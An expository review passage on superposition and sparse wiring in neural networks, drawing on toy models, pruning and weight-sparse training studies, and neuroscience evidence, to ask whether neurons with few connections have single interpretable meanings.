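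Training can produce a code of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe a network by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) that has 50 hidden neurons and learns to apply ReLU separately to 100 rare features. Each feature uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron carries 10 to 12 features, which fits the formula (50 × 12 / 6 = 100). To test whether the network uses this code, the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activations onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the strongest output moved to the other feature.

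The result depended on the penalty for errors. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features well and dropped the rest. With the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread the error over all 100. Its outputs were still somewhat too weak, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1.

### What the undrawn bias decides

A cap on fan-in limits the number of features a neuron can carry only if each incoming edge carries a single feature. In a deeper layer, an edge can start from a neuron that already carries several. For example, a neuron in the layer after the four-neuron code could read neurons 1 and 2, each with a weight of 1. Its activation would be ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + b), where b is its bias.

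When the six features are presented one at a time, the neuron responds only to {1,2} if its bias is −1. That feature gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while {1,3}, for instance, gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With a bias of 0, the neuron responds to every feature except {3,4}, which uses neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2.

The two versions look identical in a diagram that omits biases, so a reader can't tell which neuron responds to one feature and which responds to five. In the 100-neuron code, the same change of bias makes a neuron with two incoming edges respond to 197 features instead of one.

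A bias of −0.9 gives an intermediate case, in which the neuron outputs 1.1 for {1,2} and 0.1 for each of the other four features. Whether it counts as monosemantic depends on whether activations as small as 0.1 affect later layers. Even with a bias of −1, the neuron has a single meaning only if features are rare, because {1,3} and {2,4} together also activate it.

### Computing with shared neurons

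So far, the network has only stored features and read them back, but networks also have to compute new features from old ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of rare features that could be positive or negative. A separate circuit for each feature would need two ReLU neurons, one for each sign. The trained network used fewer hidden neurons than features. In one pattern that Elhage and colleagues traced, a feature wrongly excited an unrelated output through one neuron, but another neuron pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

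Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study a more demanding task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). A network receives m features, each present or absent, and has to detect every pair that is present together. Detecting one pair is a logical AND, which a neuron can compute as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The simplest design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

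Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active whenever at least two of its features are present. To detect one pair, a readout averages all the neurons connected to both features. Other pairs usually activate only a few of these neurons, so the average stays close to the correct value. For a maximum error of ε, the number of neurons grows as log⁸m/ε², far more slowly than the number of pairs.

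The wiring in this design is sparse. In the proof, each feature connects to each neuron with probability log²m/√N, where m is the number of features and N is the number of neurons. Substituting N = log⁸m/ε², where ε is the error, gives ε/log²m. For a million features and an error of 0.1, with base-2 logarithms and all hidden constants set to 1, about 0.025% of the possible edges exist. Each neuron still has about 250 incoming edges and responds to any of the roughly 31,000 pairs among the features connected to it.

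The theorem holds only when features are either present or absent, the number present at once stays below a fixed limit, and m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is already about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, so the formula cannot be used to estimate the size of a practical network.

Hänni and colleagues extend the design to inputs that are themselves in superposition. According to their theorem, the number of neurons then grows roughly as √m, although their abstract gives the larger figure m^(2/3). The layer first has to separate the overlapping inputs, so its weight matrix is the sparse random matrix multiplied by a matrix of readout directions. Such a product generally has few zeros, so the diagram of the actual weights is dense even though the logical design is still sparse.

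They also prove that a linear readout can recover every AND from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A probe can therefore find the AND of two features even if the network never uses it.

### A limit on computation, and what it means for sparse networks

Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network that must compute F different ANDs in a specified order. The same architecture must be able to compute any such list of ANDs with suitable weights.

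The proof works by counting the possible tasks. Different tasks need different weights, and B bits can describe at most 2ᴮ different settings. The weights therefore need at least log₂(number of tasks) bits, and this logarithm grows as F log F. A related task is to put 1,000 items into a requested order. There are 1000! possible orders, so the weights need about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is at least 1,067 weights, which would fit in a 33-by-33 matrix.

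A square matrix for n neurons has n² weights, so the number of neurons needed grows only as the square root of the number of weights. For networks with a fixed number of such layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, Adler and Shavit conclude that computing F features requires at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons. Therefore n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can store a number that grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that uses about √F log F neurons, which is close to the minimum.

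The limit applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, and a single task can take fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues' network computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons. That is fewer neurons than the limit would require if the list of ANDs could vary, but the network always computes the same complete list. The proof also assumes that each feature is either present or absent, and the bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The bound still holds when the network makes some mistakes, and even when no more than two features are present at once.

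The figure n²/log n assumes that all n² weights are available. In a sparse network, there are fewer weights, but each one carries extra information through its position. If a neuron can receive an edge from any of n others, it takes log₂n bits to say which one. A layer with a fan-in of d has n·d edges, so describing it takes about n·d·log₂n bits. These bits must cover the F log F bits that the tasks require. F lies roughly between n and n², so log F is at most about twice log n, and the logarithms cancel up to a constant. The limit becomes

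F ≤ constant × n·d

With 10,000 neurons and a fan-in of 10, for example, n·d is 100,000, while n²/log₂n for a densely connected layer is about 7.5 million. Hidden constants make both figures rough, but halving the number of edges halves the limit for the sparse network. Adler and Shavit conclude that one can sparsify a model only so far before it loses some of the functions it could compute.

This supports the view that sparse wiring makes neurons easier to understand. Sparse wiring restricts superposition but doesn't rule it out, because a fan-in of 10 still leaves room for several features per neuron. Spreading each feature over more neurons makes the code more reliable by reducing interference, but with sparse wiring it also limits how many features the network can carry. If the fan-in is capped at 4 and each feature needs five neurons, the formula n·d/c gives only 0.8 features per neuron.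 Superposition then has no advantage, because the network could carry more features by giving each one its own neuron.

A penalty on weights also favours dedicated neurons if there are enough for each feature to have its own. Six features with a neuron each need 6 edges into the hidden layer and 6 out of it, while the four-neuron code needs 12 and 12. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating their directions by 45° increases the number of incoming edges from two to four and the total absolute weight from 2 to about 2.83, so L1 regularization discourages the rotation. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation of why the circles in their modular-addition network lined up with individual neurons.

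Networks trained without a penalty on edges are under less pressure to use few of them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies computing ANDs in a toy model with few neurons but plenty of weights. Its title describes the resulting circuits as dense, and the model doesn't approach the theoretical limits. These bounds only establish what is possible, so how often trained sparse networks share neurons has to be measured.

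### Sharing when there is room for everyone

Lecomte and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in networks with room for every feature, and call this incidental polysemanticity. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, random initial weights can give several features a head start on the same neuron. Noise in the neurons, or a penalty that encourages sparsity, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues establish this mechanism in simplified models and observe it in trained ones.

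Such accidents would be common if features were assigned to neurons at random. With six features and six neurons, the chance that at least two features land on the same neuron is 98.5%. With sixty neurons, it is still about 23%. A weight penalty may not separate two such features afterwards, because they need two incoming edges in total whether they share a neuron or not. A later ReLU can still distinguish them if one has a positive weight and the other a negative one, as long as they rarely occur together.

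Features may also share dimensions because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week, whose order and cycle a network may need to represent. It contrasts these with features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which can share dimensions simply because they almost never appear in the same input. The paper calls this second kind of sharing "incidental interference". It saves space, whereas Lecomte and colleagues' incidental polysemanticity occurs when there is no need to save space.

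These causes call for different remedies. Adding neurons relieves a shortage but only makes accidental sharing less likely, and separating the days of the week could hide the cycle that connects them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in toy models with 1,000 features, the degree of superposition also changes with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. More frequent features also tend to be better represented than rare ones.

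## Does sparse wiring give neurons a single meaning?

A neuron in a sparsely wired network can still carry several features, so only experiments can show whether neurons in trained networks do. The answer also depends on how strictly researchers test a neuron's label, and their tests have differed greatly in strictness.

### What a label has to explain

Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for something they share. Suppose a neuron is active on 5,000 of 100,000 sentences, and the ten strongest activations all come from sentences about songs. Those ten are 0.2% of the sentences that activate the neuron, and the other 4,990 could be about songs or anything else.

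A researcher has to check a neuron's label on every kind of input the network handles to show that the neuron has one meaning. Examples written for one task leave out most kinds of input. A neuron that distinguishes single from double quotation marks in a set of test snippets may respond to something else in code without quotation marks.

A neuron's label also has to cover its weak activations. The next layer adds up its inputs, so ten neurons with activations of 0.1 contribute as much as one with an activation of 1 if their outgoing weights are equal. So a neuron that responds strongly to songs and weakly to dates can still pass on information about dates.

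The size of an activation needs an explanation too. If the neuron outputs 2 for some songs and 6 for others, the label "songs" doesn't account for the difference. Gao and colleagues hold that one must either explain the size of the activation or claim that it doesn't matter, which is itself testable.

### A label that changed with the dataset

The meaning a neuron appears to have can depend on the text used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model. They used several sources of text and kept the network's weights the same. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked what particular songs mean. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels,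 they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. BERT has dense wiring, but the same problem could affect neuron labels in a sparse diagram.

The researchers tested whether neuron 221 was unusual by showing two annotators sets of ten sentences, without saying which sets were a neuron's top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Across four datasets (those three and a broader sample of Wikipedia), each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

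Random mixtures of neurons did just as well, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets. But "neuron" here means one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final hidden state. These numbers resemble the channels of a residual stream, where no activation function favours the individual axes. The result therefore isn't strong evidence against neurons as units, since it may not carry over to the hidden neurons inside a layer.

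The ten sentences in a set often had something in common, but not necessarily because of the neuron. BERT places similar sentences close together in its activation space, so the ten that lie farthest along almost any direction are often neighbours with a shared topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences farthest along a direction have different topics in different datasets. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one reporting 1.6 per direction examined and another about 0.6.

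A broader test on the same activations was more encouraging. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal bands and counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) appeared in each band. In any one dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Some directions therefore have a stable relation to the input, but finding it requires looking at the whole range of activations and at several datasets.

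### Pruning a finished image network

Researchers prune a network by deleting some of its weights after training, then training the rest further to recover accuracy. Deleting individual weights removes edges but keeps every neuron, so researchers can compare the same neurons with many edges and with few.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, in rounds. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. (The paper describes removing the weights with the highest magnitudes, which must be a slip, because the standard method it cites removes those with the lowest.) After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained and accuracy still matched the original. With 10% left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and it fell faster after that.

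They judged the units near the end of the network with a method called network dissection. In this kind of network, a unit applies the same weights at every position in an image. The method marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with areas that people have labelled with a colour, texture, object or scene. It then divides the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. A unit counts as interpretable if the result is above 0.05 for some concept.

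This test is easy to pass. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 100 pixels, and 10 pixels are in both sets. The score is 10/190, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 90% of the pixels it marks lie outside the dog.

Among 2,048 units, the number that passed stayed level until 16.8% of the weights remained and then declined gradually, much as accuracy did. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern, which held in all three networks that Frankle and Bau trained from different starting weights. They had considered that pruning might improve interpretability by removing clutter, or harm it by forcing the network to compress its concepts, but it did neither until it also reduced accuracy.

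Many units nevertheless changed meaning. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their label, even though the total number of interpretable units hardly changed.

Network dissection checks whether a unit matches at least one concept. A unit that detects both dogs and cars passes as easily as one that detects only dogs, and the method ignores all but the strongest activations. Frankle and Bau's result is therefore good evidence that pruning doesn't make more units match a recognisable concept, but it doesn't show whether pruning removes a unit's additional meanings.

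### A pruned vision transformer with a control

Frankle and Bau compared pruned networks with the original dense one, so they couldn't separate the effect of losing weights from the effect of further training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removes 70% or 90% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and trains it further. Zhang also gives an unpruned copy the same further training to separate the two effects.

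For each class, Zhang scores the 50 hidden neurons in the last block that matter most. One score, discriminability, measures how well a neuron's activation separates images of the class from other images, and ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). The other, label entropy, measures how widely the neuron's activation spreads over the 1,000 classes. For example, a neuron that responded equally to 25 classes and to no others would have an entropy of 3.23. The table gives the results for one pruning method, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight and typical input.

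| Model | Discriminability | Label entropy | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 3.23 | 25 |
| Unpruned, trained further | 0.773 | 3.40 | 30 |
| 70% pruned, trained further | 0.791 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 90% pruned, trained further | 0.774 | 3.80 | 45 |

Comparison with the control shows that the further training causes most of the large drop in selectivity seen after pruning, and that the 70% pruned model is slightly more selective than its unpruned counterpart. But in an older model, DeiT-B, pruning made the neurons less selective than the control's. At 90% pruning, the neurons in DeiT-III separate their class no better than the control's and respond to more classes, and the model also loses about twenty points of accuracy.

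Zhang measured how much more cleanly the weights split into groups than the same weights in shuffled positions. This gap rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. A diagram of the pruned network would therefore show clearer clusters, although its neurons are no more selective.

Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about one class, and repeated this for 100 classes. The sets from pruned models contained about a third and a ninth as many weights as those from the original. The sets held 22.8% of the original model's weights and 24.2% of the weights left in the 70% pruned model, which is 7.3% of the original total. The threefold reduction therefore comes from pruning throughout the network. The sets' share of the network's nodes rose slightly, from 15.0% in the original to between 15.6% and 15.9% in the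 pruned models, or more than 11,000 nodes per class.

These sets do contain what a class depends on. Zhang pruned the model without further training, which damaged the classes' scores. Restoring the lost weights inside a class's own set undid 93% of that damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

The neuron scores only measure selectivity for ImageNet's classes. A neuron that detects fur would respond to many kinds of animal and appear unselective, even if fur were its only meaning. Network dissection partly addresses this by also testing whether neurons respond to textures and colours. The two studies use different architectures and measures, and neither shows that pruning reliably makes neurons' meanings clearer.

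### Training with few weights from the start

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI make networks sparse during training. After every update, they keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If a matrix had the four weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the limit was two, only 0.9 and −0.5 would remain. Training still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if its next update makes it larger in magnitude than a weight that was kept. The limit tightens gradually, usually over the first half of training.

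Gao and colleagues make activations sparse as well as weights, keeping only the largest quarter of activations at most points in the network. They found that some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability. They also found that sparser weights made residual stream activations sparser without any direct pressure, and let more neurons be active before features became polysemantic. The two kinds of sparsity evidently work together, so it's hard to say how much of any clear meaning comes from the wiring alone.

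Their circuit for closing a quotation is the best case for labelling individual nodes. The model reads Python code in which a string opens with a single or double quotation mark, and must close the string with the same mark. In the earliest layer, one neuron activates positively for both marks, and a second activates positively for the double mark and negatively for the single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The sign of the copied number determines which mark the model predicts.

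The circuit relies mainly on the two neurons and two channels in the attention head. These four components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 allow the same components to take part in other tasks. Gao and colleagues find the total of 41 encouraging because it is small enough that one might understand the circuit without looking at examples of the task.

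Gao and colleagues' other two circuits are harder to isolate. One counts how deeply lists are nested. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the description leaves out further components with another 1,217. The other circuit tracks whether a variable is a string or a set, and its seven channels have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues expect both to be difficult to trace without examples of the task, although they chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple.

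Gao and colleagues then checked the string-closing nodes on code from the whole training distribution. Some of the nodes kept a single meaning, but others didn't. They show one example, the point where the attention layer writes to one channel of the residual stream. Its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero everywhere else. They include typical activations as well as extreme ones, which makes this a much stronger test than a list of top examples. However, they say they cherry-picked this node, and they don't report what share of nodes would pass.

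In the more complex circuits, they write, concepts are often still "smeared" over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition within small groups of nodes may help the network, which fits the finding that giving each feature several neurons reduces interference. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of units, while the auxiliary models that researchers use to separate features often have millions.

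### Does an on-or-off label suffice?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the size of an activation matters. They replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values, a low one if it fell below a threshold and a high one otherwise. If the circuit still performs its task, labels that describe only when a node is on or off capture most of what matters for the task.

The replacement often worked, although the results were noisy. It tended to work better in larger models with the same number of nonzero weights. In models of a fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller, but the replacement generally worked less well, which means the activations were harder to describe as on or off. This may be because a network with fewer connections has to convey more through the size of each activation.

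In the circuit for nested lists, one channel represents nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1, then two brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, and so does one bracket in 20. This average alone doesn't distinguish a long nested list from a short flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. "Nesting depth" is a reasonable label for the channel, but knowing only whether the channel is on or off isn't enough to predict this mistake, which depends on how the size of its signal is calculated.

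A node can have a single meaning and still fail the two-value test, as a neuron that outputs the temperature would. The test shows how much a label leaves unexplained, not how many features share a node. Whether the model really uses the circuit is a separate question from both. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that circuits pruned from these models can look interpretable without being faithful.

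### Clear neurons with dense wiring

A neuron can have a fairly clear meaning without sparse wiring. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a small language model on children's stories. Despite the title, the model's weights are dense. Each layer has 8,192 hidden neurons and keeps only the 8 largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. Every neuron has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, so a diagram of one layer would need about 4.2 million lines.

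To test the neurons' labels, Korznikov and colleagues had an OpenAI language model describe each of 100 random neurons from the text that activated it most. The language model then used only that description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The language model was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a model with ordinary activations and the same prediction loss. A model with the same number of neurons but no limit on activity scored 66.7%, so the extra neurons explain only a small part of the improvement.

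This test is stricter than a list of top sentences because it also includes passages where the neuron is silent. It still favours strong activations, because Korznikov and colleagues chose the active passages in proportion to activation strength. All the passages came from simple stories, so the labels have not been tested on a different dataset, as the label of neuron 221 was when it failed.

Korznikov and colleagues then compressed one of these layers. They trained 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to reproduce the outputs of its 8,192 sparse neurons. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

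To follow the meanings, they measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active, and the other way round. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one dense neuron. One dense neuron, for example, combined four unrelated patterns:

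- the word "own", followed by parts of the body
- the word "they", followed by verbs
- the word "together", followed by "again" or "in"
- the word "upon", followed by expressions of time

The figure of 150 follows almost directly from the 20. If 8,192 features each use 20 of 1,024 neurons, each neuron must serve 8,192 × 20 / 1,024 = 160 features on average, by the same count of connections that gave F = n·d/c. The more informative result is that each old neuron's activity is concentrated in about 2% of the new neurons instead of spread over the whole layer.

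Average activity can be misleading, because it links a dense neuron to whatever else happens while that neuron is active. Korznikov and colleagues report that sparse neurons that are often active together map to similar groups of dense neurons. This result is partly built into their measure, which averages over many of the same inputs for sparse neurons that are active together. Comparing weights is a more independent check. A dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of its associated sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 (where 1 means the same direction), compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

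This is the most direct demonstration here of neurons with mixed meanings replacing neurons with fairly clear ones in a model of real language. The smaller number of neurons may not have been the only cause, because the dense layer also lacked the limit of 8 active neurons. The full-width model without that limit scored only 66.7% on the label test, so removing the limit alone might have mixed many of the meanings.

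### Why pruning and sparse training may give different answers

Zhang suggests that pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised, while sparse training can organise the computation around the few weights available. The usual pruning rules rank weights by size, or by size and typical input, without regard to what a neuron represents, so they aren't designed to remove one of a neuron's meanings and keep another. Zhang also cites Yan and colleagues (2026), who rewrote the weights of trained language models as sparse factors and found smaller circuits. Their procedure creates new units instead of keeping the old ones, as pruning does.

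Frankle and Bau's experiment doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. After every round, they reset the surviving weights almost to the start of training, so the network could have organised itself differently, yet its units became no clearer. The start wasn't completely fresh, however, because the finished dense network had determined which connections survived, and the weights resumed from values they had reached in earlier dense training.

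The amount of sparsity may matter as much as the timing. A hidden neuron in Zhang's model has 768 incoming edges, so about 77 remain after 90% are removed, which is still more than enough to allow polysemanticity. The four components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges between them. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, one weight in a thousand is nonzero. No pruned network in these two studies came close to that without losing much of its accuracy.

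Pruning individual weights also leaves the number of neurons unchanged, so a network that had too few neurons still has too few. Gao and colleagues instead widened their models while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, and found that both capability and interpretability improved. This agrees with the earlier argument that pressure to use few edges favours dedicated neurons only if the network has enough neurons for its features.

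Together, the studies give little reason to assume that a node with few edges has a single meaning. Pruning left neurons about as interpretable as before, and by some measures less so. Training with sparse weights produced some nodes with one meaning and others that perform a function jointly, but Gao and colleagues give no score for individual neurons comparable with the other results. A densely wired network with very few active neurons scored best on a test of labels.

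None of these experiments isolates the effect of sparse wiring on a neuron's meaning. That would require training networks of the same architecture with different numbers of nonzero weights from the start, leaving their activations unrestricted, and testing labels for random neurons in each network the same way. Zhang proposes part of this experiment, training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. But Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

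## Do wiring costs make neurons specialise? Evidence from brains and brain-like networks

The argument for locality regularization comes from brains and combines two claims: wiring costs produce modules, and the individual neurons then have clear roles. Biologists have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, for a few small nervous systems, so they can check how much they can infer about what a neuron does from its connections.

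### What the worm's map settled

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. *From the connectome to brain function* (Bargmann and Marder, 2013) reviews the research that followed. A worm backs away from a light touch on the head and speeds up after a touch on the tail. To find the neurons responsible, researchers used the map to choose candidates, killed them with a laser and watched which responses disappeared. By 2013, experiments like this had identified a role in at least one behaviour for more than 60% of the worm's neuron types.

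The connections were much harder to interpret. The touch neurons in the tail form 31 synapses (points of contact) with 11 types of neuron, but the worm needs only one of those types to respond to a touch on the tail. For the head, the essential link consists of 2 synapses out of 58. If a diagram drew each line with a thickness proportional to its number of synapses, that link would get about 3% of the total thickness. Most early guesses about how signals travel through the mapped connections were wrong.

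Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, analysed newer and more complete maps of the worm's wiring in both sexes. The neurons fall into 10 groups that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, but the functions of many individual neurons are still unknown. This wiring therefore gives better evidence about modules than about single neurons. It also can't show that wiring costs created the modules, because there is no worm without those costs to compare it with.

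### One map, several circuits

Bargmann and Marder argue that anatomy alone isn't enough because one wiring diagram supports many possible circuits. The worm's ADL neurons, for example, detect a pheromone. Their chemical synapses make the worm avoid it, while their electrical connections to another neuron help make worms gather. Which behaviour occurs depends on the circumstances, so the label "pheromone avoidance" would leave out the neurons' role in gathering.

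A cluster of about 27 neurons in the crab produces two rhythms of stomach movement, one fast and one slow. Some of the neurons switch from one rhythm to the other, so the members of each circuit change while the wiring stays the same. In a computer model with five neurons, changing any one of three sets of connection strengths could switch the central neuron between a fast and a slow rhythm.

Some signals don't use the mapped connections. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, can spread beyond a synapse and change how neurons respond for seconds, minutes or hours. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene activity data to map where some of these signals probably go in the worm. Most of this signalling happens outside the network of synapses.

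Recordings of activity can be just as ambiguous as wiring. In *Understanding Brains*, Marder recalls that nine possible circuits connecting three types of lobster neuron all fitted the recordings she and Judith Eisen made. They found the right one by inactivating neurons one at a time and in pairs. In the worm, some researchers now activate one neuron with light and image how the others respond. The Simons Foundation (2022) describes this as measuring "causal connectivity".

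Only part of this argument applies to artificial networks. An ordinary artificial network has no neuromodulators, and its owner can look up every weight and bias. But the input determines which of its ReLU neurons are active, so one wiring diagram can still represent several working circuits.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Suppose a monkey sees a red or green shape on the left or right of a screen. One neuron has an activation of 1 for every red shape and 0 for every green one, so it responds to a single task variable, colour. Another neuron has an activation of 1 for a red shape on the left and 0 otherwise. It has mixed selectivity, which means it responds to a combination of task variables. The mixing is nonlinear because colour affects this neuron only when the shape is on the left. A neuron that added 1 for red and 1 for left would mix the variables linearly.

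Nonlinear mixing lets the next neuron separate combinations that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose the monkey must press a button for red on the left and for green on the right, but not for the other two combinations. Let c be 1 for red and 0 for green, and l be 1 for left and 0 for right. A readout neuron fires when a weighted sum of c and l exceeds its threshold. It must fire when both are 0, so the threshold has to be negative. It must not fire when only one of them is 1, so each weight has to be at or below the threshold. The two weights then add up to less than the threshold, so the neuron doesn't fire for red on the left, as it should.

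Adding a neuron q that is active only for red on the left solves the problem, because the sum 1 − c − l + 2q equals 1 for the two combinations that require a button press and 0 for the other two. Adding a neuron with the activation c + l doesn't help, because the readout could already form that sum.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. After removing individual neurons' selectivity for one aspect of the task from the data, they could still decode that aspect from the neurons' combined activity.

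They also measured the dimensionality of the activity, the number of independent directions in which it varies. In the example with the shapes, c and l place the four combinations at the corners of a flat square. Adding q lifts one corner off the plane, and this third dimension lets the readout work. In the monkeys, dimensionality was high on correct trials and collapsed when they made mistakes. This links mixed selectivity to behaviour only by correlation, since a lapse of attention, for instance, could have caused both the mistake and the drop in dimensionality.

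Mixed selectivity, which is easy to confuse with superposition, describes how one neuron responds. Superposition requires a group of neurons to represent more features than it has neurons. The three neurons c, l and q carry only two variables, so this isn't superposition, even though q has mixed selectivity. Nonlinear mixing adds dimensions so that later neurons can separate more combinations. Superposition fits features into fewer dimensions than there are features, and works well only if the features are rarely present together. The monkey's task doesn't meet that condition, because every trial has both a colour and a position.

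Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on the variables the experimenter chose. For example, q is monosemantic if "red on the left" counts as one feature, but mixed if only colour and position count as features.

Studies differ on how common such neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both of these cortical areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded to just one factor (the number, its order or the decision) and others responded to combinations.

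A network can have mixed selectivity without learning it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* tested a simulated reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections stay fixed while only its output connections learn. In 99.9% of its 1,000 units, the response to the animal's choice depended on the phase of the task. Recurrent wiring therefore seems to produce mixed selectivity by default, and wiring costs are one possible explanation for neurons that have a single role instead.

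### Modules in networks with a wiring cost

*Growing Brains* directly tests whether wiring costs produce modules. It places 400 recurrent neurons on a 20-by-20 grid and trains them using the distance penalty and swaps of brain-inspired modular training. The network learns 20 simple tasks based on experiments with rodents and monkeys. Many of the tasks share steps, so the network can reuse a group of neurons across tasks.

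The researchers measured how much each neuron's activation varied in each task, then grouped neurons with similar profiles across the 20 tasks into functional modules. About 100 neurons remained important, mostly near the middle of the grid, and neurons in the same module tended to be neighbours. Most strong connections were short, but the distribution of their lengths had a second peak at longer distances, which the researchers attribute to links between modules.

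Some clusters could arise by chance, so the researchers shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. They measured how many neurons had no neighbour from their own module and how widely each module was spread. The network trained with the distance penalty and swaps was clearly more clustered than the shuffled versions. Networks trained with L1 regularization or no penalty weren't, which is unsurprising because nothing in their training depends on a neuron's position. More interestingly, neurons with similar functions ended up together in the first network even though its penalty contains no term for function.

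For the same number of active neurons, or the same total wiring length, the clustered network made fewer errors than one trained with L1 regularization. On a harder set of 84 tasks, with the neurons arranged in a line, clusters appeared again, but the trade-off between errors and sparsity was about the same as with L1.

However, earlier recurrent networks trained on tasks of this kind had formed functional modules without a wiring cost, so the penalty did not create the division of labour. The members of a module were scattered in those networks, and the distance penalty put them next to each other. This is good evidence that wiring costs can organise neurons in space, but weaker evidence that they make neurons specialise.

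A module can also be specialised even if its neurons aren't. If all four combinations in the coloured-shapes task are equally common, a neuron that is active for both red shapes has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A neuron that is active for red on the left and green on the right has activations of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Both have a variance of 0.25. If they also matched on the other tasks, they would be grouped into the same module, although one responds to colour alone and the other only to combinations. *Growing Brains* measured how much each neuron's activation varied in each task, but didn't test what any of the neurons responded to.

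Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues described another spatially embedded recurrent network in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2023. They too gave neurons positions in space and added a position-dependent term to the training objective. In the University of Cambridge's account, Achterberg argues that the need to solve problems with few resources helps explain why brains are structured as they are. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), the network developed some key characteristics and tactics similar to those of human brains.

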